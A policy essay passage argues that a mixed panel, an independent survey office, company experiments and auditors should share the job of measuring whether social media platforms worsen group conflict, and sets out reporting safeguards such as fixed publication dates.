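Letting each platform define conflict is convenient for lawmakers, but the company may pick a measure on which it already does well. Giving the choice to a government could be worse, because a ruling party might class criticism of itself as polarizing and use the published scores to press platforms to demote its opponents. Academics have fewer such incentives, but they are unelected and may not know which groups are in conflict in a particular place.

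It is safer to divide these powers among several bodies. A panel that includes local mediators and members of the groups in conflict could choose the groups and questions, and a university or independent statistics office could run the outside survey. The company would have to run its own experiments, because it alone controls the feed and knows who received which version. Auditors could check that it had surveyed the people it said it had. Regulators in Britain and Australia already regularly survey people about their experiences online, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that such surveys can be used to check companies' claims without access to their data.

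The panel should also set the publication date before anyone sees the results, so that a company can't delay a bad reading until after an election or a share sale. Each report should include the question wording, the response rate, the margin of error and any tests that found nothing. The panel should state when a sample is too small to detect a plausible harm, because readers could otherwise assume that the platform is safe. In a tense country, publishing how much each ethnic group dislikes the others could inflame the conflict, so the panel might release only a national average and give the details to the auditors and mediators.
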